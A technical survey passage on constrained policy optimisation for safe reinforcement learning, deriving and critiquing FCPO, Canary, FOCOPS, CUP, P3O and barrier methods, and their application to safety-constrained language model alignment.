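Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the other weakness of CPO, that its update problem may have no solution when a policy is far over its limit. Their method, FCPO, keeps the trust region but turns the cost limit into a penalty. Write e for the new policy's predicted excess, c + u. FCPO introduces a slack variable ξ and solves

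maximise surrogate return − κ max(0, −ξ) subject to e + ξ = 0 and average KL ≤ δ

The slack is the margin that the new policy should have. Because it is allowed to be negative, leaving the policy unchanged is always permitted, and no recovery rule is needed. If κ is at least as large as the correct Lagrange multiplier, the penalty does not change the solution of a feasible problem.

FCPO solves this with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a problem into parts and updates them in turn. On each batch it repeats three steps:

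1. Improve the policy on the surrogate return minus (ρ/2)(e + ξ + ν/ρ)², where ρ is a fixed weight.
2. Choose the slack ξ that minimises κ max(0, −ξ) + (ρ/2)(e + ξ + ν/ρ)².
3. Add ρ(e + ξ) to the multiplier ν.

Working out the slack by hand reduces the last two steps to one:

ν ← min(κ, max(0, ν + ρe))

This is the usual update of a learned multiplier with a ceiling of κ, so FCPO is partly a Lagrangian method, even though it starts from a penalty. The squared term in the policy step also depends on the current excess. Sun and colleagues compare the combination to the PID controllers that others use to damp oscillations. In addition to a cost critic, FCPO needs a slack and a multiplier for each constraint. In practice, it uses PPO's clipping and stops its passes over a batch when the KL divergence exceeds the limit, so it needs no conjugate gradients.

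Sun and colleagues prove that an exact version of the method never increases the constraint violation and, once the policy is feasible, improves reward without breaking the limit. As with CPO, the practical algorithm drops the error terms that this guarantee depends on, because keeping them would make its steps tiny.

In tests on four speed-limited locomotion tasks and four navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25, FCPO had the highest reward on all eight and met the limit on six. The largest gap was for a swimming robot, where FCPO earned a reward of 147 at a cost of 19.4 and no other method earned more than 45. FCPO exceeded the limit on the two goal tasks, with costs of 29.8 and 31.4.

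The small error margins on these scores understate the uncertainty. Each score comes from a model trained with one fixed seed and evaluated with ten others, so the margins leave out variation between training runs. The evaluation also removed randomness from the policy's actions, which raised FCPO's reward on one task from about 47 in training to 96. In one row of the table, P3O's scores are identical to CPO's, apparently because of a copying error.

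Changing κ from 5 to 40 hardly affected the results. On the ant task, reward stayed between 3,145 and 3,192 and cost between 21.4 and 23.5. One would expect this if κ is only an upper limit that the multiplier rarely reaches.

### Limiting the chance of a costly run

All these methods limit average cost, so a policy can satisfy them and still have an occasional disastrous run. Tangri and Calliess instead require that the total cost of a run exceed d with probability at most p. Their version of CPO, called Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the tail of any distribution from its mean and variance alone. If σ is the standard deviation of a run's cost and J_C is below d, then

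P(cost of a run > d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − J_C)²)

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most p gives

J_C + σ √(1/p − 1) ≤ d

For p = 0.02 the square root is 7, so the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs followed a normal distribution, about two standard deviations would be enough. With a limit of 150 and a standard deviation of 10, Canary would allow an average cost of up to 80, whereas a limit on the average cost alone would allow up to 150.

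Canary's update uses the squared form, (1/p − 1)σ² − (d − J_C)² ≤ 0. Because squaring removes the sign, a policy whose cost is far above the limit could satisfy this, so Canary keeps the ordinary limit J_C ≤ d as a second constraint. It linearises both constraints and solves for a step with two cost multipliers, which takes three conjugate gradient solves.

Calculating the variance requires the average of a run's squared total cost. This square isn't a sum of ordinary per-step costs, so Tangri and Calliess keep a running total, y, of the cost before each step and use it to work out how much each step adds to the square. Without discounting, a step with cost C adds C² + 2yC. For example, three steps that each cost 1 add 1, 3 and 5, which sum to 9, the square of the total cost of 3. Because these amounts depend on earlier costs, the policy and critics receive y as part of the state, along with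 the current discount factor if there is one. A second cost critic learns to predict the squared total cost.

A simpler approach is to give CPO a cost of 1 for each run that exceeds d and limit the average of that cost to p, but with p = 0.02 and 100 runs in a batch, only about two runs would provide any information. Limiting the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst 2% of runs, also relies on very few runs. Canary learns from every run that incurs a cost, so its estimates stay usable for small p as long as most runs incur some cost.

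Tangri and Calliess compared these approaches with p = 0.02 and 30 seeds per task. In EcoAnt, an ant runs on a limited battery, in PointGoal, a robot steers around hazards, and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid with icy tiles. The table shows averages over the second half of training.

| Task and limit | Method | Runs over the limit | Seeds that met the 2% target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
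| EcoAnt, 150 | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CPO, 0/1 cost | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CPO, CVaR | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal, 100 | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO, 0/1 cost | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CPO, CVaR | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake, 5.5 | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CPO, 0/1 cost | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CPO, CVaR | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary was the safest method on every task but earned 30–67% less reward than CPO with the 0/1 cost. On PointGoal, the CVaR version met the target as often as Canary and earned 60% more reward. None of the compared methods limited average cost, so the experiments do not measure how much reward an agent loses by switching from an average limit to a tail limit.

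Canary's safety also depends heavily on Cantelli's inequality being conservative. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every seed violated the Cantelli constraint by the end of training, with the average cost typically 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations below the limit, respectively, instead of the required 7. The actual risk was still below 2% for most seeds. But assuming a normal distribution instead would have underestimated the chance of exceeding the limit on EcoAnt by a factor of about two million.

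## FOCOPS: find the best policy first, then fit the network to it

CPO, PCPO and C-TRPO all look for a good change to the network's parameters. FOCOPS, by Zhang and colleagues, first solves the shared update problem over all policies, choosing the action probabilities in each state freely, and then trains the network to imitate the solution. The first problem is convex because average advantages are linear in the action probabilities and the KL divergence is convex in them, so solving it requires no Taylor approximation or matrix H. However, the algorithm used in practice takes several shortcuts, the largest of which concerns the cost constraint.

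### The best policy of any kind

As in CPO, put a price ν on the cost constraint and a price λ on the trust region. After multiplying the constraint by 1 − γ, the quantity to maximise is

E[ A − νA_C ] − λ KL(π ‖ πₖ) − ν(1 − γ)c + λδ

with states from πₖ and actions from π. Since the states are fixed, each state has its own separate problem. The probabilities in a state must add up to 1, so at the best policy the derivative is the same for every action:

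A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a) − λ log( π(a|s) / πₖ(a|s) ) = constant

Solving for π gives

π\*(a|s) = πₖ(a|s) exp( (A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a)) / λ ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The new policy multiplies each old probability by a factor that grows with the action's reward advantage and shrinks with its priced cost advantage. The price λ acts as a temperature. A low λ concentrates the policy on the best action, while a high one leaves it close to πₖ.

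In an invented example, one state has three equally likely actions, with A = (1, 0, −1), A_C = (2, −1, −1) and λ = 1.5. The first action earns the most reward and is the only one with above-average cost. If ν = 0, the factors are about 1.95, 1 and 0.51, and the new probabilities are about (0.56, 0.29, 0.15). If ν = 1, A − νA_C is (−1, 1, 0), and the new probabilities are about (0.15, 0.56, 0.29).

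At this temperature, the right cost multiplier for a policy exactly at its limit is 0.47. It keeps the probability of the costly action at one third and moves probability from the third action to the second, which has the same cost and a higher reward. Of the two earlier multipliers, the first lets cost rise, and the second lowers cost more than necessary and loses reward.

| λ | ν | New probabilities | Average reward advantage | Average cost advantage | KL divergence |
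|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | (0.56, 0.29, 0.15) | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.133 |
| 1.5 | 1 | (0.15, 0.56, 0.29) | −0.14 | −0.55 | 0.133 |
| 1.5 | 0.47 | (0.33, 0.44, 0.23) | 0.11 | 0 | 0.035 |
| 4.05 | 0 | (0.42, 0.33, 0.26) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.020 |
| 2.01 | 0.48 | (0.33, 0.41, 0.25) | 0.08 | 0 | 0.020 |

The last two rows also respect a trust region of δ = 0.02. In the fourth, the policy is so far below its limit that cost does not matter, and in the fifth it is exactly at the limit. The right temperature differs by a factor of two between them. In theory, both prices come from the dual problem:

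minimise λδ − ν(1 − γ)c + λ E[ log Z(s) ] over λ > 0 and ν ≥ 0

### Fitting the network

A neural network usually can't represent π\* exactly, so FOCOPS minimises the average of KL(π_θ ‖ π\*) over the recorded states, where π_θ is the network's policy. Substituting the formula for π\* gives, in each state,

KL(π_θ ‖ π\*) = KL(π_θ ‖ πₖ) − (1/λ) E[ A − νA_C ] + log Z(s)

with actions from π_θ. The term log Z(s) does not depend on the network's parameters, so it drops out of the gradient:

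∇KL(π_θ ‖ πₖ) − (1/λ) E[ (∇π_θ(a|s) / πₖ(a|s)) (A − νA_C) ]

Here the actions come from πₖ, so the recorded batch is enough. Ordinary backpropagation computes everything else.

The algorithm never evaluates π\*. Multiplying the loss by −λ gives, up to a constant, the surrogate for A − νA_C minus λ times the KL divergence. This is the Lagrangian from the start of the derivation, restricted to policies the network can represent. Adding a cost penalty and a KL penalty to the usual surrogate would therefore give the same loss without the exponential formula.

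For small steps, minimizing the FOCOPS loss gives CPO's formula. The KL divergence is then ½ xᵀHx, and the loss is smallest at x = (1/λ) H⁻¹(g − νb), with a factor of 1 − γ absorbed into λ. With CPO's multipliers from the running example, λ = 10/3 and ν = 16/15, gradient descent would end at CPO's step of (−0.02, 0.07). It would start out along g − νb, or about (−0.07, 0.93), because the gradient of the KL term is zero at the old policy. As the policy moves away, the KL term changes the direction of descent. If H is badly conditioned, gradient descent can take many steps, just as the conjugate gradient method can take many iterations.

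### Prices that are not solved for

Finding the exact Lagrange multipliers requires Z(s), an average over all actions in each state. For a robot with eight continuous joint torques, this is an eight-dimensional integral, and a batch normally contains only one action per state. Zhang and colleagues therefore fix λ in advance, at 1.5 for the speed-limit tasks and 1.0 for the circle tasks. They chose these values by trial and found that results depended only moderately on λ.

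The cost price has to change during training. The derivative of the dual with respect to ν is

−(1 − γ)c − E[ A_C ], with actions from π\*

(The paper's statement of this result prints the reward advantage in the last term, but its own proof ends with the cost advantage, which is correct.) Zhang and colleagues argue that π\* is close to πₖ, under which cost advantages average zero, and set the last term to zero. Gradient descent on what remains gives

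ν ← min( ν_max, max(0, ν + αc) )

where the learning rate α has absorbed the factor 1 − γ. In the experiments, α was 0.01, ν started at 0, and ν_max was 2.

The term FOCOPS discards is as large as the one it keeps when ν is positive and at its correct value, because the derivative is then zero. The discarded term is the predicted effect of the next update on cost, and without it ν responds only to a violation that has already happened. In the three-action example with c = 0 and ν = 0, the rule leaves ν at 0, and π\* then raises the average cost advantage by 0.69. CPO would have raised its multiplier before taking the step.

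The update rule for ν settles in the right place, because once the policy stops changing, its average cost advantage is zero, and a positive ν below its cap can stay constant only if the policy's cost equals the limit. Until then, ν carries over from one batch to the next and can overshoot, like the learned multipliers in primal-dual methods. In practice, FOCOPS is closer to PPO-Lagrangian than its derivation suggests. Both adjust their multiplier by the measured violation, and they differ mainly in how they keep the policy near the old one.

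### Two brakes on the update

FOCOPS makes several passes over each batch in minibatches. In the speed-limit experiments, a batch held 2,048 environment steps and a minibatch held 64. With up to 10 passes, an update could take up to 320 gradient steps. Two rules limit how far these gradient steps can move the network.

The first is a filter on individual states. If the KL divergence in a sampled state already exceeds δ, FOCOPS leaves that state out of the gradient, so the state's own loss can't push the policy further there. The filter also removes the KL term that would have pulled the policy back, and updates for other states can still change the policy in that state because all states share the network's parameters.

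The second is early stopping, which ends the update when the average divergence across the batch exceeds δ. FOCOPS keeps the gradient step that pushed the divergence past δ, so the new policy can end slightly outside the trust region.

Early stopping matters because a fixed λ does not keep π\* inside the trust region. In the example, λ = 1.5 and ν = 0 gave a divergence of 0.133, more than six times the δ of 0.02 in the speed-limit experiments. An update aimed at such a policy would stop well before reaching it. The step length would then depend mainly on δ, and λ would affect how strongly the KL term changes the update's path.

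### What remains of the worst-case bound

Zhang and colleagues prove that CPO's bound on how far a new policy's cost can exceed the limit also holds for π\*, if the current policy is feasible and the Lagrange multipliers are exact. The proof doesn't cover the network that collects the next batch, which is a different policy trained towards a π\* computed with approximate multipliers.

Let e be the network's predicted excess, which is c plus the surrogate change in cost. If the network's average divergence from the old policy is at most δ, CPO's bound still holds for it in a weaker form, with d + e in place of d.

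CPO's line search keeps e at or below zero when it starts from a feasible policy. FOCOPS does not compute e after the fit, and a Lagrange multiplier that is too low can leave e positive. Omitting this check does little to weaken the theoretical guarantee, since the bound is too loose to be informative anyway. The omission matters more in practice, because even a rough test on the surrogate cost would reject some bad updates.

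In return, FOCOPS has no infeasible case. The loss is well defined for any ν, so a policy that starts above its limit needs no recovery step. The simulated swimmer and the ant on the circle task both started above their limits, and ν rose until each policy became feasible.

### Speed limits and circles

The main experiments put a speed limit on six simulated robots: ant, half-cheetah, hopper, humanoid, swimmer and walker. The cost at each step was the robot's speed, and each limit was half the cost PPO reached after a million steps of unconstrained training. Costs were discounted with γ = 0.99, so a robot moving at a steady speed of 1 had a cost return of about 100. The baselines were CPO and two methods with learned multipliers, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. Each figure is an average over 10 seeds.

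| Task (limit) | | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103.12) | Reward | 1,291 | 1,586 | 1,406 | 1,830 |
| | Cost | 98.78 | 107.82 | 100.25 | 102.75 |
| Half-cheetah (151.99) | Reward | 1,141 | 1,622 | 1,471 | 1,612 |
| | Cost | 151.53 | 164.93 | 150.05 | 152.36 |
| Humanoid (20.14) | Reward | 471 | 4,062 | 3,953 | 4,530 |
| | Cost | 18.89 | 19.23 | 15.83 | 18.63 |

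FOCOPS got a higher reward than CPO on all six tasks and the highest reward of any method on five. On the sixth, the half-cheetah, TRPO-Lagrangian got a slightly higher reward but exceeded the cost limit by nearly 9%. FOCOPS's average cost was slightly over the limit on the half-cheetah (by 0.2%) and the swimmer (25.29 against 24.52), while CPO's was below the limit on all six tasks. FOCOPS also stayed close to the limit when Zhang and colleagues changed it to 25% or 75% of the unconstrained cost.

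On the two circle tasks, all methods had a cost limit of 50 and trained for 10 million steps. With the ant, FOCOPS reached a reward of 966, compared with 637 for PPO-Lagrangian and 391 for CPO. With the humanoid, it reached 1,106, compared with 1,025 for PPO-Lagrangian and 671 for CPO. Its average cost was 49.9 on both tasks, and its 95% confidence intervals for reward lay above those of every other method.

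These differences are large, but the settings favoured FOCOPS over CPO in at least one respect. FOCOPS had a δ of 0.02 on the speed-limit tasks and 0.04 on the circle tasks, while CPO had 0.01 throughout. CPO also estimated its excess on the speed-limit tasks from batches of 2,048 steps, which is about two full-length runs. An error in that estimate directly affects CPO's step, while FOCOPS's slowly changing multiplier averages over many batches. The circle tasks used batches of 50,000 steps, so small batches can't explain CPO's lower scores there, though the difference in δ might explain part of them.

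The comparison with PPO-Lagrangian is in some ways more informative, because the two methods adjust ν in nearly the same way. Any advantage FOCOPS has therefore probably comes from the KL term and the two brakes, not from handling the constraint better. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because PPO-Lagrangian earned only a tenth as much reward as FOCOPS on the humanoid in the main comparison, but 84% as much in separate runs of a million steps with the same cap on its multiplier.

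Zhang and colleagues also took each method's best seed, among those that met the limit at the end of training, and ran the finished policy on ten new seeds. FOCOPS again earned the most on five of the six tasks, but its average cost was now over the limit on three: 105.2 for the ant, 158.4 for the half-cheetah and 21.6 for the humanoid. Some increase is natural, because the chosen seeds had to have a low measured cost, and a low measurement is partly luck. The ant's excess is well within its margin of error, but the humanoid's, which is 7% of the limit, is not.

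### CUP: a reward step and a projection without curvature

Constrained update projection, or CUP, combines PCPO's order of steps with first-order training. Yang and colleagues (not the group behind PCPO) first improve reward by maximising

E[ A ] − α √KL

where α is now the weight on the distance from the old policy. They then look for the policy nearest to the result that satisfies the cost limit with a margin:

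J_C(πₖ) + surrogate change in cost + β √KL ≤ d

The term β√KL accounts for the surrogate's error. PCPO solves a linearised version of the second problem in closed form. CUP instead puts a multiplier on the constraint and updates both the network and the multiplier by gradient steps.

Splitting the update into a reward step and a projection would give the same result as FOCOPS's formula if each step used the KL divergence from new to old and found the exact best policy among all possible policies. The reward step would multiply πₖ by exp(A/λ), and the projection would multiply the result by exp(−μA_C) for some μ, which matches the formula with ν = λμ. In the three-action example, the reward step gives (0.56, 0.29, 0.15). Projecting that back to zero average cost advantage gives (0.33, 0.44, 0.23), the same policy that FOCOPS's formula gave with the right value of ν.

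CUP's practical version instead measures the divergence in the other direction and, like FOCOPS, doesn't solve for the multiplier. It evaluates the multiplier's derivative at the old policy, where the surrogate change and the KL term are both zero, leaving only the measured excess c. The multiplier therefore follows the same rule as FOCOPS's ν.

The paper's main theoretical addition is a set of bounds for generalised advantage estimation. The bounds include the number of states as a factor, except when the estimator's parameter is 0, where they reduce to CPO's. A robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, so the bounds are not finite for the paper's tasks. The safety theorem as printed also has a problem, because the excess it permits is proportional to β and vanishes when β is 0. With no margin, the surrogate still has error, so the true cost can exceed the limit.

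In the experiments, CUP stayed within the limit on all five locomotion and circle tasks and had the highest return among the methods that did so. It beat FOCOPS by 5% on the ant and by 8% on the humanoid's circle task. On the hopper, CUP had a return of 2,026 and a cost of 80.0, while FOCOPS had a return of 1,688 and a cost of 102.3, well above the limit of 83.

On the humanoid task, Yang and colleagues report a return of 1,067 for CUP and 543 for FOCOPS at a limit of 20. Zhang and colleagues had reported 4,530 for FOCOPS at almost the same limit, more than four times CUP's score. Differences in training length or code may explain the gap, but Yang and colleagues' comparison does not show that CUP beats a well-trained FOCOPS on this task.

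### The same formula for language models

The exponential policy has also become a standard tool for training language models under safety constraints. Here the state is a prompt x, the action is a whole response y, and a fixed reference model takes the place of the old policy. One scoring model rates how helpful a response is, r(x, y), and another rates how harmful it is, C(x, y). The aim is to maximise the average r, minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference model, while keeping the average C at or below d. The solution is

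π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( (r(x, y) − νC(x, y)) / λ )

Two difficulties that FOCOPS faces disappear in this setting. The model's responses do not affect which prompts come next, so using the old policy's states causes no error. Sampling many responses to the same prompt is also easy, which makes the average inside Z practical to estimate.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use this to find the multiplier before any training. They draw responses from the reference model once, score them, and minimise the dual over ν alone. The dual's derivative is d minus the average cost under π\*. FOCOPS sets this average-cost term to zero, but here a weighted average over the stored responses estimates it for any ν. Once ν is found, the model needs only one ordinary training run on the combined score r − νC, whereas primal-dual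 methods have to keep training the model while the multiplier changes.

The first algorithm, MoCAN, turns the combined scores into artificial preferences between pairs of responses. It then fits the model by direct preference optimisation, which trains on such pairs without a reinforcement learning loop. The second, PECAN, works without scoring models. It first trains one model on human preferences for helpfulness and another on preferences for safety. It then scores each response by how much each of these models raises or lowers its probability relative to the reference model.

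Huang and colleagues tested both on a 7-billion-parameter model. For MoCAN, they used 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each to find the multiplier ν for eight safety targets, and trained a model for each target. The predicted improvement in safety matched the measured one well, and the trained models nearly met their targets. PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN because the probabilities were an imperfect guide to people's preferences. The multiplier was stable with about 600 prompts, but it came out too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict targets. This is probably because a small sample may contain few very safe responses, so a larger multiplier is needed to give them enough weight.

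*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also skips the training run. The average cost under π\* never rises as ν increases, so the method finds ν by binary search. The frozen model then generates several responses to each prompt, and the method returns the one with the highest r − νC. On two models with 3 billion parameters, values of ν smaller than the computed one broke the safety limit, and larger values reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Picking the best of several responses only approximates sampling from π\*, so the success of the computed ν is partly an empirical result. Safe RLHF, which trains the model with a learned multiplier, still had the best balance of helpfulness and safety. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, changing ν made little difference, apparently because its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness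 largely moved together.

Generating text one token at a time from π\* is harder, because the exact probability of the next token depends on every possible continuation. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) avoids this by imposing a constraint at each step of generation. The solution is again an exponential reweighting, but each step has its own multiplier, which makes the constraint hold with equality whenever the base model would violate it.

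Other work again updates the multiplier during training. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the safe distribution closest to the model's current distribution over answers. This safe distribution is proportional to the current one times exp(−νC), where ν is the multiplier. The paper derives a training reward of −νC from it and alternates policy updates with gradient steps on ν.

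Fitting a network to π\* remains a weak point, as it is for FOCOPS. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) object in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that one-shot methods choose ν for the ideal distribution, which a network may not be able to match. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) alternates several times between updating the model and updating the multiplier, and bounds the remaining gap in terms of how closely the network can represent the ideal policy.

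Repeated updates bring back the problem of oscillation. In a simple example from Li and colleagues, plain gradient steps make the policy and the multiplier circle the solution and slowly move away from it. If the step size times the strength of the coupling is 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step. Li and colleagues counter this by predicting the next gradient and correcting each update accordingly. They prove that the final policy converges to the optimum for exact distributions. For networks, they prove only that it ends up near the optimum, at a distance that depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent.

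## P3O: replace the constraint with a penalty of finite size

FOCOPS needs no Fisher matrix, but its multiplier still carries old errors from one batch to the next. P3O has no learned multiplier at all. Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind FOCOPS) take PPO's clipped loss and add a penalty that is zero while the policy is within its limit and grows in proportion to any violation. The weight κ on this penalty is a fixed or scheduled number. Their main theorem states that a large enough κ, which need not be infinite, gives the same solution as the constraint. (Other algorithms share the name P3O, including one that mixes old and new data and one that trains language models on pairs of responses.)

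### The loss

Let e be a new policy's predicted excess, which is c plus the surrogate change in its cost return. With one constraint, P3O solves

maximise E[ A(s, a) ] − κ max(0, (1 − γ) e)

The function max(0, e) is called a hinge because it is flat when e is negative and slopes upward when e is positive. The factor 1 − γ puts reward and cost on the same scale, so κ can be compared directly with the multiplier ν. Each further constraint adds its own hinge with the same κ.

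Unlike a linear penalty on cost with a fixed weight, the hinge gives the policy no benefit from lowering cost further once it is below the limit. In the running example, the linear penalty with a weight of 1.5 lowered reward by 0.063 although the policy was already below the limit. A hinge with κ = 1.5 produces the same step as CPO, which raises reward by 0.12.

P3O clips both the reward term and the cost term. For the reward it keeps the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, as PPO does, but for the cost it keeps the larger, so the cost estimate is never below the unclipped one. Suppose an action has a cost advantage of +1 and the clipping interval is 0.8 to 1.2. If the new policy halves the action's probability, the action contributes 0.8 instead of 0.5, and lowering the probability further doesn't reduce the estimate. If the new policy raises the probability by 50%, the action contributes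 the full 1.5.

Under these two rules, an action with a ratio of 1.5 and reward and cost advantages both at +1 has a flat reward term, but its cost term keeps its full slope. If the hinge is active, the only remaining gradient for that action lowers its probability.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues also rescale the advantages to have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so that one value of κ can work for many tasks. This changes what κ means. If reward advantages have a standard deviation of 5 and cost advantages 0.5, a κ of 20 on the rescaled terms is equivalent to a κ of 200 on the original ones. The measured excess c must also be divided by 0.5, a step missing from the printed loss. Without it, the hinge adds quantities in different units and switches on at the wrong point.

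### Why a finite penalty can be enough

With the trust region kept in place, the running example shows what different penalties do. CPO's multiplier for this update was 16/15.

| Penalty | Step | Reward gain | Cost rise (0.05 allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRPO) | (0.10, 0.05) | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Hinge, κ = 0.5 | (0.078, 0.059) | 0.196 | 0.137 |
| Hinge, κ = 1 | (0, 0.071) | 0.141 | 0.071 |
| Hinge, κ = 2 or 20 | (−0.02, 0.07) | 0.12 | 0.05 |
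| Squared, 10e² above the limit | (0.025, 0.070) | 0.164 | 0.095 |

When κ is below the threshold of 16/15, breaking the limit earns more reward than the penalty takes away. At κ = 1, only 6% below the threshold, the policy exceeds its limit by 0.021. Above the threshold, the best step is the same as CPO's, and raising κ doesn't change it.

A squared penalty, by contrast, has zero slope at the limit. A small violation therefore adds almost no penalty, so the best step always goes somewhat over the limit, and the violation disappears only as the weight goes to infinity. The hinge has a slope of κ from the start of the violation. Optimisation textbooks call such a penalty exact.

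The proof is short. Let F be a policy's reward objective and e its excess, let F\* and e\* be the values for the best feasible policy, and let ν be the multiplier there. For every policy,

F − κ max(0, e) ≤ F − ν max(0, e) ≤ F − νe ≤ F\* − νe\* = F\*

The first inequality uses κ ≥ ν, and the second uses max(0, e) ≥ e. The third requires the best feasible policy to maximise F − νe over all policies. The final equality holds because either the multiplier ν is zero or the best feasible policy meets its limit exactly. Since F\* is also the penalised value of that policy, no policy has a higher penalised value.

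### Where the theorem fails

The third inequality is the weak point. Zhang and colleagues justify it on the grounds that the best feasible policy satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, but these only imply that the gradient of the Lagrangian is zero there. For a neural network, such a point may be only a local maximum, or not a maximum at all.

A one-dimensional example disproves the theorem. Suppose x can lie between −0.5 and 3, the reward is x + x², and the limit is x ≤ 0. The best feasible point is x = 0, where the slope of the reward, and hence the multiplier, is 1. With κ = 2, the penalised reward above the limit is x² − x, which reaches 6 at x = 3. The penalised problem therefore has an infeasible solution, although κ is twice the multiplier. Preventing this requires a κ above 4.

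But a search that starts at x = 0 doesn't find the better point, because the penalised reward falls at first and stays below zero until x = 1. A trust region that keeps x below 1 would make κ = 2 sufficient again, so small steps can make the method work where the theorem doesn't apply.

The theorem does hold if the policy can be any set of action probabilities, because the problem is then linear in the state-action frequencies. Milosevic and colleagues prove a general version for concave rewards and convex constraints, provided that some policy is strictly within the limit. Their proof also requires κ to be strictly greater than the multiplier, whereas P3O's theorem allows the two to be equal. Equality is not enough. Maximising x subject to x ≤ 0 has a multiplier of 1, and with κ = 1 the penalised objective is zero for every x ≥ 0, so all these infeasible points tie with the solution. The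 P3O proof treats such a tie as a contradiction. (In the running example, equality would happen to suffice, because the curved edge of the trust region leaves only one best point.)

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) applies a hinge penalty to language models and gives a weaker guarantee that does not need convexity. It bounds the violation instead of ruling it out. If the penalised solution exceeds the limit by e, its reward must exceed the best feasible reward by at least κe, or the feasible policy would have scored higher on the penalised objective. Rewards between −R and R can differ by at most 2R, so e is at most 2R/κ. (The paper gives R/κ, which is correct only if rewards cannot be negative.) With R = 10, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 would require a κ of at least 2,000. The paper's experiments use a moderate κ chosen by trial, so they rely little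 on the bound.

Even where exactness holds, the multiplier that κ has to exceed changes with every update. In the running example, it grows as the policy moves further over its limit:

| Excess c | Multiplier needed | Step with κ = 2 | Reward change | Excess afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 1.07 | (−0.02, 0.07) | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.33 | (−0.10, 0.05) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 2.40 | (−0.141, 0) | −0.141 | 0.009 |
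| 0.30 | none is enough | (−0.141, 0) | −0.141 | 0.159 |

As c approaches 0.158, CPO's threshold for recovery steps, the multiplier grows past any fixed κ. But even at c = 0.15, P3O with κ = 2 removes all but 0.009 of the excess. At c = 0.30, where CPO needs its recovery step, P3O keeps the same objective. It reduces the excess by 0.141 at a reward loss of 0.141, while CPO's recovery step reduces it by 0.158 at a loss of 0.19. With κ = 20, P3O's step would be almost the same as CPO's recovery step. P3O therefore needs no recovery rule and can start from any policy.

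### Too small and too large

If any sufficiently large κ gives the same solution, it seems safest to choose a huge one. Zhang and colleagues argue against this with a bound on the error from using the old policy's states. For m constraints, the loss with the old states differs from the loss with the new ones by at most

(1 + κm) γε√(2δ)/(1 − γ)

where ε is the largest average reward or cost advantage in any state, ignoring sign. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and one constraint, this is 14ε without the penalty and 294ε with κ = 20. Undoing the increase would take a δ 441 times smaller.

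The bound shows that κ multiplies the effect of a misjudged cost on the loss, but not that a larger κ makes the policy less safe. If the surrogate cost is within the limit, CPO's bound on the true cost holds for any κ. The paper's claim that too large a κ harms performance is plausible, but the theorem alone does not prove it.

The effect of a large κ on the optimiser is a more direct reason for caution. A policy just below its limit follows g, and one just above it follows g − κb, so gradient steps zigzag across the limit. In the running example, with plain gradient steps of size 0.01 and no trust region, a step from below the limit raises cost by 0.03. A step from above lowers cost by 0.01 if κ is 2, but by 0.37 if κ is 20, which is more than seven times the original margin. Optimisers such as Adam rescale these steps, but the direction still changes sharply. *CSPO* makes the related objection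 that large penalty factors amplify errors in the estimated gradients.

Because the steps zigzag, a fixed κ can have the same average effect as a multiplier of 16/15. If the steps settle around CPO's solution, the penalty must be active in a fraction (16/15)/κ of them, which is 53% for κ = 2 and 5% for κ = 20. When minibatch noise determines whether the hinge is active, a large κ therefore creates a safety margin. With normally distributed noise, the policy would have to settle about 1.6 standard deviations below the limit for the penalty to be active in only 5% of steps.

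To find a suitable κ, P3O can multiply it by a constant slightly above 1 after every gradient step until it reaches a maximum. If κ carries over between batches, it soon reaches that maximum and stays there, so it is effectively fixed after a short initial rise. In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used rescaled advantages and a fixed κ of 20, and report stable results over a wide range of κ values.

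The theory also assumes that the new policy stays close to the old one, which clipping encourages but does not guarantee. P3O's pseudocode therefore ends an update when the average KL divergence leaves a set range, whose upper end was 0.01 in the experiments. As in FOCOPS, the update stops only after a gradient step has already moved the policy outside this range.

### Penalties that act before the limit

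The hinge does nothing until the policy reaches its limit. A barrier starts earlier. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, add a logarithm of the remaining margin to PPO's clipped objective:

maximise clipped surrogate + (1/t) log(d − J_C)

Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO) gives cost a penalty weight of 1/(t × margin). With t = 20, the weight is 1 at a margin of 0.05 and 5 at a margin of 0.01. A larger t weakens the barrier and brings the solution closer to the limit.

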